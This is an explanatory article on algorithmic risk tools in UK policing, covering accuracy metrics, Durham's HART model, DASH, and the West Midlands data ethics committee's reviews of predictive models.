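# Algorithmic risk tools in UK policing and the evidence they should have to meet

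## What police risk tools predict and how their accuracy is judged

A police risk tool is a model or scoring method that estimates how likely a person is to offend, or to cause harm, within a set period. Police officers have always made such estimates in their heads when they release a suspect on bail, decide how often to visit a registered sex offender, or choose which victims of domestic abuse most need protection. UK forces now support many of these decisions with forms, and some have also built statistical models. Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) forecast reoffending by people in custody. West Midlands Police has built its own models, which an independent data ethics committee reviews. A wrong forecast can deprive a suspect of their liberty or leave a victim without help, so it matters what evidence a force has that its tool works.

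### What goes in and what comes out

The inputs are mostly records the police already hold. Custody records list a person's arrests, with dates and suspected offences. Crime records link people to reported offences as suspects or victims. Intelligence records contain reports from officers and informants, some of them unproven. To build a model, analysts take a group of people from some years ago, whose later history the force can look up. A computer then finds the combination of facts (age, past violent offences, time since the last arrest and so on) that best separates those who went on to offend from those who did not.

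For a new person, the model gives a probability or a score. Forces often divide the scores into bands such as low, medium and high, because an officer can act on a band more easily than on a figure such as 0.3. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* that the cut-offs are arbitrary, since a person scoring 29 may be rated low and a person scoring 30 medium, though their risks hardly differ. The band then informs a decision about that person, such as bail or custody, closer monitoring, or a place on a support programme. Crime-mapping software such as Geolitica (formerly PredPol) scores places instead, so that a force can send patrols to likely hot spots.

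Some risk tools contain no statistical model. Since 2009 most UK forces have used a form called DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour Based Violence). An officer asks the victim 27 questions, such as whether the incident caused an injury and whether the abuse is getting worse, and then grades the case standard, medium or high. Guidance suggests a high grade from a score of 14, but the officer's judgement also counts (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019, *Dashing Hopes?*). A high grade sends the case to a multi-agency conference that plans the victim's protection. SafeLives, the charity that first developed the form, describes it in *Risk pathways and our position on DASH* as a support for professional judgement and says that referrals do not rest on a single number. Kent and colleagues accept that its designers never meant DASH as a forecast. But the grade decides who gets help to prevent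 future harm, so they think DASH works as a forecast in practice and police should hold it to the same standard as other forecasts.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a force scores 1,000 people, flags 120 of them as high risk, and checks two years later who has committed a serious offence. These numbers are invented:

| | Offended | Did not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged high risk | 60 | 60 | 120 |
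| Not flagged | 40 | 840 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that offended, here 100 of 1,000 people (10%). Precision is the share of flagged people who offended, 60 of 120 (50%). Sensitivity is the share of offenders the tool flagged, 60 of 100 (60%). Specificity is the share of non-offenders it did not flag, 840 of 900 (93.3%). The 60 flagged people who did not offend are false positives, and the 40 offenders the tool did not flag are false negatives. Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) use the same definitions in their study of the West Midlands committee, *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*.

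Overall accuracy, the share of all classifications that were right, is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. In the table it is 90%, and a tool that flagged nobody would also score 90%. The same happens with real cases. Turner and colleagues studied 41,570 incidents of partner abuse recorded by a large UK force, in which 5.6% of victims suffered serious harm within a year. The officers' DASH grades were right 91.4% of the time. Grading no case as high risk would have been right 94.4% of the time, but would have missed every victim who later suffered serious harm. The officers gave a high grade to only 5.7% of those victims.

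Precision also falls as the base rate falls. If the invented tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is applied to 1,000 people of whom only 10 will offend, it flags 6 of the 10 along with 66 others, and precision drops from 50% to about 8%. Existing tools that forecast violent offending have an average precision of 41%, according to an overview from Palo Alto University, so most people they rate high risk do not go on to offend violently.

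All these figures except the base rate depend on the cut-off for "high risk". Researchers therefore often report the AUC, or area under the curve, which needs no cut-off. It is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen offender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-offender. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC measures only ranking, a tool that reported double each person's true risk would have the same AUC as one that reported the true risk. A calibration check would detect that error, because when a tool is well calibrated, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk offend.

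### What the evidence has to show

A model usually performs better on the data used to build it than on new data, because it has picked up some chance patterns specific to the people in the original data. Validation means testing its forecasts against known outcomes in data that the developers did not use to build it. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, reviewed 36 validation studies covering 597,665 people and found that studies typically overestimated performance when the samples were small or the tool's developers were among the authors.

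A tool that predicts accurately on new records from one group may still be inaccurate for another. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American corrections services use, was developed mainly on men, and Kent and colleagues cite research showing that it overestimated the risk of women, who reoffend less. The remedy is to test the tool on the population where officers will use it, and adjust it if necessary. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* reports such a test. The researchers followed 1,770 people leaving prison, used police data to see who reoffended, and recalibrated a tool called OxRec to fit. The AUC was 0.71. With a cut-off of 30% risk over one year, OxRec placed 74% of those who reoffended violently above the cut-off and 59% of those who did not below it. Since 31% of the group reoffended violently in that year, about 45% of the people above the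 cut-off would have done so.

Even a valid tool may not improve on the decisions officers would make without it. To find out, researchers have to compare both the tool's grades and the officers' grades for the same cases with what later happened. But a high grade leads to help or supervision, which may prevent the harm, and a correct warning will then appear in the records as a false positive.

A separate question is whether using the tool improves anyone's life. A forecast prevents nothing by itself, and practitioners do not always act on it. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* describes an earlier review of 14 studies of whether practitioners do so. In two of the studies, over 70% of the sample used the tool to manage risk, and in four, fewer than half did. In 2019, ten years after police adopted DASH, Turner and colleagues knew of no evidence that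 it prevented crime. Kent and colleagues suggest that certain trials that randomise whole groups could separate a tool's accuracy from the effects of the help it triggers, though such trials would need substantial resources and national approval.

### Biased records and unequal groups

Nearly all of this testing relies on police records, which show whom officers arrested or charged, not everyone who offended. If 200 people reoffend in each of two groups of 1,000, but the police catch all 200 in the heavily patrolled group and only 100 in the other, the first group will appear twice as risky. A model built on those records will reproduce the gap, and validation will not expose it because the test data contain the same gap. Deleting race from the inputs may not help, since other facts about a person can stand in for it. Kent and colleagues therefore treat a tool's accuracy as accuracy at predicting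 recorded outcomes. They add that good tools can reduce the problem, particularly if they forecast violent crime.

Unequal base rates cause a second difficulty, and this one arises even if the records are perfect. Suppose that 100 people in the first group of 1,000 really do reoffend and 200 in the second, and that the tool has a precision of 50% and a sensitivity of 60% in both. In the first group it flags 120 people, of whom 60 reoffend. The other 60 are false positives among 900 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 6.7%. In the second group it flags 240 people, of whom 120 reoffend. That leaves 120 false positives among 800 people, a rate of 15%. Someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged for belonging to the second group. The general relation is:

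false positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

If sensitivity and precision are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool makes no false positives. Analysts can make the false positive rates match only by letting sensitivity or precision differ between the groups. To bring the second group's rate down to 6.7%, the tool can wrongly flag only 53 people. If precision stays at 50%, it will then catch 53 of the 200 reoffenders instead of 120. If it still catches 120, its precision rises to 69%, so people labelled "high risk" in the second group are more likely to reoffend than those given the same label in the first.

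Equal precision is only one part of calibration. Among people the tool did not flag, 4.5% of the first group and 10.5% of the second reoffend, so a "low risk" label means a different level of risk in each group. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed in 2016 that, outside a few special cases such as identical base rates, no tool can be calibrated in each group and also have equal error rates in each. The dispute over COMPAS involved this conflict. The news organisation ProPublica found more false positives among Black defendants than among white ones, and the developer answered that the measured reoffending rates of the two groups differed. Kent and colleagues would keep calibration, because without it officers must guess what a score means for each group. How many false positives to accept is then an ethical choice, which they think depends on what happens to the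 people flagged. For example, giving extra protection to too many victims is easier to defend than holding too many suspects in custody.

### Is an imperfect tool better than none?

Kent and colleagues developed their paper from a working group at the Ethox Centre, an ethics institute at the University of Oxford. Thirteen academics and police staff met in November 2024, and five more experts contributed separately. Kent and colleagues ask police decision-makers to require full reporting of calibration as well as ranking, to seek assessments by people other than the developers, and to fund independent studies where none exist. They also argue that an imperfect tool is often better than none, because police have to judge risk somehow, and human judgement is also biased, inconsistent from case to case, and much harder to audit. Two of the authors declare that they have helped to develop risk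 tools, but the paper does not discuss this.

The group relies on a 2025 meta-analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues for the claim that tools are more accurate than unstructured judgement, meaning a professional's estimate without a form or score. The meta-analysis pooled 31 studies that compared the two directly. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues had earlier found that no existing review made this comparison directly, and that 89% of the underlying studies had serious flaws. The new result is good evidence that structured tools are, on average, more accurate than unaided professionals.

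An average over other tools and populations is weaker evidence for any particular tool in a British police station. By the working group's own reasoning about validation, it cannot establish the accuracy of the tool a force is about to use. Being better than unaided judgement also means little if unaided judgement is poor. Ryland, Burghart and colleagues (2025), in *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage*, looked at 28 tools in 29 studies and found pooled AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, with the lowest figure for partner violence. They called the evidence for routine use limited, although some newer tools did well. Seena Fazel, a psychiatrist at Oxford, is an author of both that review and the working group's paper.

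DASH is the best-studied British case, and it only partly supports the argument. In Turner and colleagues' data, the officers' grades had an AUC of 0.544, barely better than chance. A statistical model using the same 27 answers reached 0.596. When the model flagged the same share of cases as the officers, precision rose from 8.1% to 10.2%, or about two more correct warnings in every hundred. Help given to high-risk victims may have made some correct warnings look wrong, but officers had graded only 3.7% of cases high, too few to affect these results much. In *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026) corrected for that effect and still found officers' predictions poor, in some cases worse than chance. Using information from outside the questionnaire improved the predictions of more skilled officers but worsened those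 of less skilled ones.

These results support the working group's low opinion of human judgement, but the officers in both studies were already using an imperfect tool, and neither study shows how they would have done without it. Turner and colleagues tried eight statistical methods on the form's answers. None made the form predict well, and simple logistic regression did about as well as any, because the answers contained so little information. Better inputs may matter more than better methods. A 2025 policy brief from the Centre for Economic Performance (CEP) at the London School of Economics reported that DASH assessments had missed 1,702 of 1,917 repeat attacks, and that models using criminal histories could catch up to 1,234 of those missed. The brief does not give the number of false alarms these models would produce, though it recommends a second screening to remove them.

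Police chiefs decided in 2022 to replace DASH with another questionnaire, DARA, but 20 of the 39 forces that answered a freedom of information request were still using DASH in August 2025, according to the BBC's *Domestic abuse screening tool doesn't work, minister says*. "Better than none" is a reasonable argument for keeping a weak tool while a force tests a stronger one, especially where a high score brings help. Where a high score can keep someone in a cell, the force needs to do its own comparison of the tool and its officers on the same cases before the scores influence what officers do.

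## Durham's HART model: how it was built, tested and withdrawn

Durham Constabulary compared HART with its officers on the same suspects, but it started using the forecasts before it had the results. Geoffrey Barnes, a criminologist at the University of Cambridge, built the model with the force. Sheena Urwin, then Durham's head of criminal justice, tested it in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (2016), her master's thesis, which Barnes supervised. The main evidence on HART therefore comes from people who built or ran it.

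### How HART made a forecast

Barnes used records of about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. Each event is one arrest and the decision that followed, such as charge, bail or release, so someone arrested five times appears five times. For each event, the data contained 34 predictors and a record of the next two years. Most predictors concerned past offending, such as the number of violent offences, age at first offence and years since the last one. Others were the suspect's age, gender and home area, and the number of intelligence reports the force held about them, whatever the quality of those reports.

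HART put each suspect into one of three bands:

- **High risk:** a new serious offence within two years, such as murder, wounding, robbery, a sexual offence or a firearms offence.
- **Moderate risk:** a new offence within two years, but not a serious one.
- **Low risk:** no new offence within two years.

In practice an "offence" meant an arrest by Durham police. Urwin examined three suspects whom HART had rated low risk but who, according to the data, then committed a serious offence. Police had dropped the later case against two of them, and a court had acquitted the third.

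HART used a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether a suspect is under 25 and then whether police have arrested them for violence before, until it reaches a forecast. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its data. A random forest therefore builds each tree from a different random selection of cases and predictors, so that the trees make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Each of HART's 509 trees produced one vote for high, moderate or low risk, and the band with the most votes became the forecast.

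The vote could be close. The model rated the suspect whom the court later acquitted as low risk by two votes, with 198 for low, 196 for moderate and 115 for high. But the charges that followed were grievous bodily harm and arson with intent to endanger life.

### Checkpoint and the preference for cautious errors

Durham police used the forecasts in Checkpoint, a programme that offered suspects help with problems such as addiction or homelessness as an alternative to prosecution. Those who completed it avoided a conviction. Only people with a moderate rating could join, according to *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, a 2018 WIRED UK article.

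Urwin calls a forecast "dangerous" if it puts the risk too low and "cautious" if it puts the risk too high. The worst dangerous error is a low rating for someone who then commits a serious offence, because a member of the public is badly hurt. The force regarded a cautious error mainly as a waste of police attention. People building a random forest can decide in advance how many errors of one kind they will accept to avoid one of the other, and Durham chose to accept more cautious errors. When Barnes built the model, it wrongly rated 2.8 cases high for every serious case it failed to rate high.

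Cautious errors also harm suspects. Someone wrongly rated high risk could not join Checkpoint and so lost a chance to avoid a criminal record.

### The 2013 validation

Urwin ran HART on all 14,882 custody events from 2013 and checked what happened in the two years after each one. The table gives the results as percentages of all events.

| HART's forecast | Serious offence followed | Only lesser offences followed | No offence followed | Total |
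|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.26% | 10.01% | 2.23% | 18.49% |
| Moderate | 4.88% | 32.53% | 13.55% | 50.95% |
| Low | 0.73% | 5.81% | 24.02% | 30.55% |
| Total | 11.86% | 48.35% | 39.79% | 100% |

HART chose the right band in 62.8% of cases, the sum of the diagonal from top left to bottom right. This was lower than the 68.5% estimated from the original data by testing each tree on cases held back from it. Performance fell most in the high band. Sensitivity to serious offences fell from 72.6% to 52.75%, so HART failed to flag almost half of the serious cases. The precision of high forecasts fell from 48.5% to 33.8%, so about two in three were wrong.

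Rating everyone moderate would have been right 48.35% of the time, so HART did add information. Urwin did not run the harder test of comparing HART with a simple rule based on age and criminal record. Such a rule might have achieved much of the same improvement, because people in the low band had an average of 0.6 previous offences, compared with 20 in the moderate band and 32 in the high band.

She suggests that accuracy fell partly because crime was changing. Recorded sexual offences rose steeply, but the share of custody events followed by a serious offence rose only from 11.2% to 11.9%. Repeat arrests may be another reason. The original procedure may have built a tree using one of a person's arrests and then tested it on another. If so, the tree was tested on much of the same history it was trained on, and the accuracy estimate was too high.

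Urwin also concludes that HART adjusted to the new conditions by becoming more cautious, but a finished model cannot adjust to outcomes that have not happened yet. Across all three bands, HART made 2.26 cautious errors for every dangerous error, up from 1.94. In the high band, however, it became less cautious, wrongly rating 2.2 cases high for every serious case it failed to rate high, down from 2.8.

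The table also raises doubts about HART's value to Checkpoint. According to the Law Gazette, Durham's chief constable at the time said the main reason for using HART was to ensure that people chosen for the programme did not go on to commit serious crimes. But a serious offence followed 9.6% of moderate forecasts, compared with 11.9% of all custody events, so choosing people from the moderate band would have reduced the risk of a serious offence only slightly.

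### The 98% and 88% figures

HART became known for much better figures than these. In 2017 the BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported that low-risk forecasts had been accurate 98% of the time and high-risk forecasts 88% of the time.

The 98% and 88% figures follow from Urwin's table under a loose meaning of "accurate". Of about 4,550 low forecasts, 108 (2.4%) preceded a serious offence, so 98% did not. Of about 2,750 high forecasts, 332 (12%) preceded no offence, so 88% preceded an offence of some kind. The thesis gives the same error rates, 2.38% and 12.06%, and uses the first to say that Durham can be 98% sure of avoiding the worst error. On this reading, a high forecast counts as accurate even if police next arrest the suspect for shoplifting. By HART's own definitions, 78.6% of low forecasts and 33.8% of high forecasts were correct.

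HART's ratings were a real improvement on the baseline, but a smaller one than it appears from the headline figures. No serious offence followed 88% of all the custody events, compared with 98% of those rated low risk. Some offence followed 60% of all the events, compared with 88% of those rated high risk.

In a 2018 University of Cambridge feature, Barnes described HART as "98% accurate at avoiding" the most dangerous error. The feature also gave the overall accuracy of about 63%, but a reader could easily take Barnes to mean that HART identified 98% of dangerous suspects. A serious offence followed 1,765 of the custody events in 2013. HART had rated 931 of them high risk, 726 moderate and 108 low.

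The 88% figure does not show that in 54% of the high forecasts, the suspect went on to commit only lesser offences. Durham had designed Checkpoint for these moderate-risk people, but their high rating would have excluded them from it.

### HART against the custody officers

From September 2016, custody officers made their own forecasts without seeing HART's. They predicted whether Durham police would arrest each suspect for a new offence within two years, and whether any such offence would be serious. Urwin compared the officers' forecasts with HART's in 888 cases involving adults and found that they agreed in 56.2% of them. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) gives a figure of 55.5%.

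This is weak agreement, because the officers and the model would have agreed about 45% of the time by chance, given the proportions of suspects each rated high, moderate and low. HART rated 15.1% of suspects high and the officers 6.4%, and they both chose high in only 14 cases. The officers rated almost two-thirds of suspects moderate. Urwin suspects they were avoiding the mistakes they would most regret, at either extreme.

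The force had to wait two years for each suspect's outcome before it could compare HART's predictions with the officers'. The results came out in January 2022 and covered people who entered custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%, according to *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022). A local news site carried almost the same text in *AI can predict reoffending, university study finds* (Walker, 2022). Phrases such as "our communities" suggest that the force wrote it.

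Neither article gives the number of cases, so the gap of 1.6 percentage points could be due to chance. They also omit the share of suspects in each outcome group, which is needed to tell whether HART or the officers were more accurate than a rule of rating everyone moderate. Picking one of the three risk bands at random would be right a third of the time, so the campaign group Fair Trials was wrong to compare 53.8% to flipping a coin.

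HART's low-risk forecasts were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the officers' forecasts. A fuller comparison would also include how many serious offences followed low-risk ratings from HART and from the officers.

The remaining result is hard to interpret. Thompson reports that HART had identified as high risk 89.8% of those who returned to custody for a serious offence, and that officers had identified 81.2%. As described, these figures are sensitivities, but they do not fit the earlier data. HART's sensitivity in 2013 was 53%. If about 12% of suspects again went on to a serious offence, officers would have needed to rate at least 9.6% of all suspects high to identify 81.2% of them, but in Urwin's sample they had rated only 6.4% high. The 89.8% is more likely to be the share of high forecasts followed by any offence, as the earlier 88% was. Barnes does not appear to have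 published the full study that would settle the question, although the chief constable had promised peer review and publication.

HART went into use before the last two-year follow-up ended in October 2019. Urwin told MPs in December 2017 that officers sometimes went against its forecasts, so officers could already see them.

Lawrence Sherman, a Cambridge criminologist who helped develop HART, told the BBC in 2017 that the force would introduce it in a randomised experiment. Officers would see the forecasts in only some cases, which could have shown whether HART improved their decisions. The results from 2022 cover only the accuracy of the forecasts. A separate randomised trial compared outcomes with and without Checkpoint for people rated moderate risk, but it tested the programme rather than HART.

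### Postcodes and marketing profiles

Two of HART's predictors, the first part of the postcode and a code from Mosaic, described where a suspect lived. Mosaic is a system that the credit-checking company Experian sells for marketing and public services. *Police use Experian Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions* (2018), by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, found that Mosaic had 66 categories, with names such as "Disconnected Youth" and "Asian Heritage". Experian built the categories from data that included benefits, exam results, health and names linked to ethnicity. Durham had paid £25,913 for the system.

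Big Brother Watch called the profiles crude and offensive, and Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* later called them racist. HART used only the 28 codes most common in County Durham, so some of the criticised categories may not have affected any forecast. But a code can be a proxy for poverty or ethnicity even if its name is neutral.

Urwin replied for the force that it had bought Mosaic to understand local communities and improve its engagement with them. She said the code was one variable in the initial model and the custody sergeant always made the final decision. HART's developers had also told a parliamentary inquiry that living in a particular postcode had no direct effect, because the model combined the postcode with all the other predictors. This does not answer the objection, because a predictor combined with others can still give two people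 with the same record different ratings. The force could have found out how much the area data mattered by rebuilding HART without them and comparing the forecasts.

In a 2017 draft of their paper, Oswald and colleagues recognised another danger: if police send more officers to areas with high forecasts, the extra arrests will make those areas appear even riskier in a later version of the model. They wrote that Durham was updating HART and aimed to remove one of the two area predictors. WIRED UK reported that this was the postcode, which would have left the Mosaic code in place. The count of intelligence reports carries a similar risk, since officers write more reports about people they already watch. People in the high band had an average of 71 reports, while those in the low band had fewer than 2.

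HART did not use race, and Urwin thought racial bias might be less of a concern in Durham because 97% of the people arrested there were white. This also makes bias difficult to detect, because the 2013 data would have contained only about 450 custody events involving people who were not white. At the average rate, a serious offence would have followed about 50 of them.

### ALGO-CARE and the case for controlled use

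Oswald and colleagues used HART to develop a checklist for police forces called ALGO-CARE. Marion Oswald and Jamie Grace are legal academics. Their two co-authors were Urwin and Barnes, so half of the team had built or run the tool under discussion. The checklist has eight parts, and its main questions are these:

| Part | What a force should ask |
|---|---|
| Advisory | Does an officer keep the discretion to decide? |
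| Lawful | Is the intrusion on privacy necessary and proportionate? Will the tool demonstrably improve the current system? |
| Granularity | Are the categories detailed enough? Are the data sound, and how often do they need refreshing? |
| Ownership | Can the force inspect and change the code, and who will maintain it? |
| Challengeable | How will the force check for bias and tell people that it has used the tool? |
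| Accuracy | Can the force validate the tool periodically and justify its false positives and false negatives? |
| Responsible | Is the use fair, transparent, ethical and in the public interest? |
| Explainable | Can the force explain the effect of each factor, with an expert's help if necessary? |

HART's trees contained more than 4.2 million decision points, and Oswald and colleagues accept that outsiders would need a huge amount of time to understand them. Durham refused to publish the code but offered to show it to a regulator. HART was meant to be advisory, but Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) doubts that officers would comfortably overrule a tool designed to find dangerous people they might miss. Officers sometimes had good reason to overrule it, because HART used only Durham's records and could not take account of a violent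 history elsewhere in the country.

The checklist has no pass mark. One of its questions is whether a force can justify its false positives, but it sets no limit on how many are acceptable. Dillon Reisman of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, told WIRED UK that accountability "can never just be a checklist" and that police must also ask whether to use such tools at all.

Under human rights law, police who interfere with someone's privacy must show that the interference is proportionate to a legitimate aim. This is hard to show for a new tool because nobody yet knows how much good it will do. Oswald and colleagues propose an "experimental" form of proportionality, in which a force may use an unproven tool in a controlled way for a limited time. They would exclude some decisions, such as those that affect the right to life or the basic elements of a fair trial. They also warn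 against holding algorithms to a standard of accuracy that human decisions do not meet.

The argument is stronger for evidence that only live use can supply, such as how officers respond to a forecast, than for evidence about accuracy. Durham had shown that a force can run a model in the background, hide its forecasts and compare them with officers' judgements before they affect any suspect. A time limit would also need to allow for follow-up. If a model forecasts two years ahead, a force has to wait at least two years after the last case to validate the live results.

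### Why Durham stopped using HART

Durham Constabulary said in 2022 that it had stopped using HART because of the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model to meet ethical and legal standards. It did not cite poor accuracy. Urwin had suggested in 2016 that the force consider how often to rebuild HART and what that would cost.

Thompson's report of the statement dates the end of HART to September 2020, while Fair Trials and Kent and colleagues give 2021. Fair Trials learned through a freedom of information request that HART had assessed 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021, many of them more than once. The totals for the risk bands add up to 22,665 assessments, of which 3,292 were high risk. Some were made when officers could not see the forecasts, so fewer could have influenced a decision. Durham has not released figures on how many of these people it then prosecuted or sent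 to Checkpoint.

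## The West Midlands data ethics committee and the tools it reviewed

Most of the evidence on HART came from people who had built or run it, but in the West Midlands a committee from outside the force questions its models while they are still proposals. West Midlands Police set up a Data Analytics Lab, an in-house team of data scientists, in 2018. In 2019 the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, created the data ethics committee to advise on the lab's work. The committee was the first of its kind in UK policing, and it has also reviewed models from the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a project that West Midlands Police led for several forces with Home Office money.

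### How a review works

Under the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *Terms of Reference*, members typically include two data scientists, a human rights expert, a senior civil servant and four residents of the West Midlands. The force, the commissioner's office, a human rights campaign group and a crime prevention organisation each supply a representative. Members are unpaid. The commissioner appoints the chair, who cannot be the representative of the force or the commissioner's office. Marion Oswald, who helped write the ALGO-CARE checklist, chaired the committee from its first meeting until at least 2024.

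About a week before each quarterly meeting, members receive a briefing paper on each project, covering its purpose, data and method. Lab staff present the project, answer questions and leave. The committee can then ask for more information, or advise the force to approve the project, approve it with minor or major amendments, or reject it. Once a project is in use, the committee can advise the force to continue or change course.

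The chief constable decides what happens next, and the commissioner must also agree if the project is not purely operational. They must consider the committee's advice but need not follow it, though they should normally give reasons if they don't. The committee has no budget or powers of its own. The commissioner's website carries the briefing papers, minutes and advice, except for anything the chief constable and commissioner keep confidential. By July 2024 the committee had met 20 times, and the minutes of all but the latest meeting were public.

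Members sometimes have little time to consider a project. In July 2020 the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee (2020) considered eight projects in a meeting scheduled for two and a half hours, or less than 20 minutes each. It asked for more information on three, approved three with amendments and advised rejecting one. The lab had already abandoned the eighth, a model to predict violence from reports of community tension, because it found no usable link between the two. Members suggested that the lab bring fewer projects and evaluate them in detail before starting similar ones.

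### The offender management model

Integrated Offender Management is a scheme in which police supervise offenders and help them stop offending, for example with job training or drug treatment. The lab built a tool to help officers choose whom to work with. It combines a harm score, based on how recent, frequent and severe a person's offences are, together with drug misuse and intelligence reports, with a model that estimates the probability that an offender will move to high-harm crime within two years. The lab measured harm with the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which weights offences by sentencing guidelines. Murder scores 5,475 and stealing electricity scores 1, according to West Midlands Police's *Ethics Committee* (2020).

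The committee considered the model at its first formal meeting. The West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *Notes of meeting held Wednesday 03 April 2019* (2019) record that members supported the model's aim but had many questions, including what officers would do with the forecasts and how the lab knew that its intelligence was reliable. Members asked for more information, and asked again three months later. By then, according to the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *Notes of meeting held Wednesday 24 July 2019* (2019), they had learned that the force managed about 6,000 offenders, while the model's output covered roughly 48,000. The force could not manage that many and believed that many of them did not need managing. Members called validation "absolutely essential" and wanted evidence that officers were missing very high-risk offenders, since the model's purpose was otherwise unclear.

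The original model used stop and search records, including those of searches in which officers found nothing illegal. Members objected that records of these unsuccessful searches might reflect police bias rather than a person's behaviour. The lab removed them when it rebuilt the model, and a police representative later said that this had not reduced its accuracy. The model still used records of searches that found something, and these could also reflect bias because officers can only find a knife or drugs on the people they choose to search.

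The lab had left ethnicity out of the model, but committee members asked whether other inputs could stand in for it. The lab tried to predict people's ethnicity from those inputs and could not, which is useful evidence that the model had no hidden marker for ethnicity. But the model could have been less accurate for some ethnic groups, because inputs can produce more false positives in one group even when they are too weakly related to ethnicity to predict it. To check for this, the lab would have to compare error rates across groups.

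In 2019 the model covered only people who had been charged or convicted, which committee members welcomed. One member later credited the committee with this restriction, but Oswald and colleagues found that the lab's papers suggest the model had never included people who were only suspects.

The dispute began in 2022, when the lab evaluated a trial of the tool in two offender management units and recommended including suspects (West Midlands Police, 2022). The lab argued that offender managers already used such information and that it could help them to step in before someone committed another crime. West Midlands Police (2024) later proposed a new dashboard with harm scores for both suspects and charged offenders, leaving out suspects whom an investigation had eliminated. Some committee members still objected in June 2024. They were concerned about the presumption of innocence and a possible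 surge in the number of people flagged as high risk, and asked for assurances about anyone flagged on suspicion alone.

Many offences never lead to a charge, so a tool that ignores suspicion will miss some dangerous people. But some suspicions are wrong, and the police will tend to have more of them about people they watch closely. The force could test how much the data on suspicions help by scoring the same people with and without those data and comparing both sets of scores with later charges.

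### How accurate were its forecasts?

In 2020 the committee asked NDAS to describe errors as numbers of people rather than percentages. NDAS had just given members inconsistent percentages for a model meant to find cases of modern slavery. It said the model had a recall, or sensitivity, of 60.6% but missed 17.02% of cases. By the formula NDAS gave for recall, the model missed 39.4%.

For the offender management model, the force reported an accuracy of 0.92, a sensitivity of 0.75, a specificity of 0.93 and a precision of 0.38, calculated between September 2021 and April 2022. Together, the last three figures imply a base rate of about 5.4%. Among 1,000 offenders, the results would look like this:

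| | Moved to high-harm crime | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 41 | 66 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 880 | 893 |
| Total | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

The model flagged 107 people, 41 of them correctly. Its accuracy was 92%, but a model that flagged nobody would have achieved 94.6%.

The lab had flagged people whom the model gave a probability of at least 0.6. If those probabilities had been well calibrated, at least 60% of the people flagged would have moved to high-harm crime, but only 38% did. Timing may explain part of the gap. The model forecast two years ahead and the lab wrote its evaluation in October 2022, so if the forecasts dated from 2021 or 2022, some of the 66 people counted as false positives could still have moved to high-harm crime within the two years. The lab found the figures hard to interpret because few people had moved to high-harm crime during the period, and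 the number classed as high harm had jumped in January 2022 for reasons it could not explain.

Precision had also fallen since the original tests. Oswald and colleagues suggest that if it stayed low, police should perhaps use the model only to identify people unlikely to move to high-harm crime. The figures do not clearly support this, because 98.5% of unflagged people did not move to high-harm crime, compared with 94.6% of all offenders. A flagged person was seven times as likely as the average offender to move to high-harm crime. That may be good enough for offering someone drug treatment, but not for searching their home.

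A version rebuilt in 2022 had much better precision in early results. By then, however, the trial had found that offender managers made little use of the forecasts, except perhaps in borderline cases. The dashboard proposed in 2024 omitted the predictive model. Oswald and colleagues describe adding suspects as partly a remedy for low precision, but it could not serve that purpose if officers no longer saw the forecasts.

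### The Most Serious Violence model

The National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS) intended its Most Serious Violence model to predict which people known to the police would commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. NDAS's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) describes three kinds of input: a person's history in police records, including the number of times they had been a victim; language related to guns and knives, which software searched for in written reports; and how closely the person was linked to people charged with serious violence. NDAS left out ethnicity, gender and location.

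The developers trained a random forest on data from before 2014 and tested it on data from 2015 and 2016. They reported a precision of 54% in the West Midlands and 74% in West Yorkshire, and told the committee that the model was nearly ready for use. A reviewer from outside the project had examined the method and results for the company delivering it. NDAS also wanted an independent academic evaluation but had not yet arranged one.

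In March 2020 the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) told the committee that its developers had found a coding error in the definition of the training data while preparing the model for use. The developers said they could not predict a first gun or knife offence "with any degree of precision" from the data available. Neither the earlier review nor testing on later years, normally a good safeguard, had exposed the error.

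One committee member called the error a "stark reminder" that a bad model could lead police to act against people without good reason. Another asked why NDAS had started looking for alternative forecasts before working out why this one had failed. The committee advised NDAS to consider whether police data contained enough relevant information to predict violence at all.

#### The redesign of July 2020

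Four months later the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS, 2020) returned with a new version and confirmed that the true precision of the original had been "significantly lower" than 54% and 74%. NDAS had compared five definitions of the outcome and got the best results from predicting any serious violence, whether or not it was a first offence or involved a weapon. Precision was still below the level first claimed.

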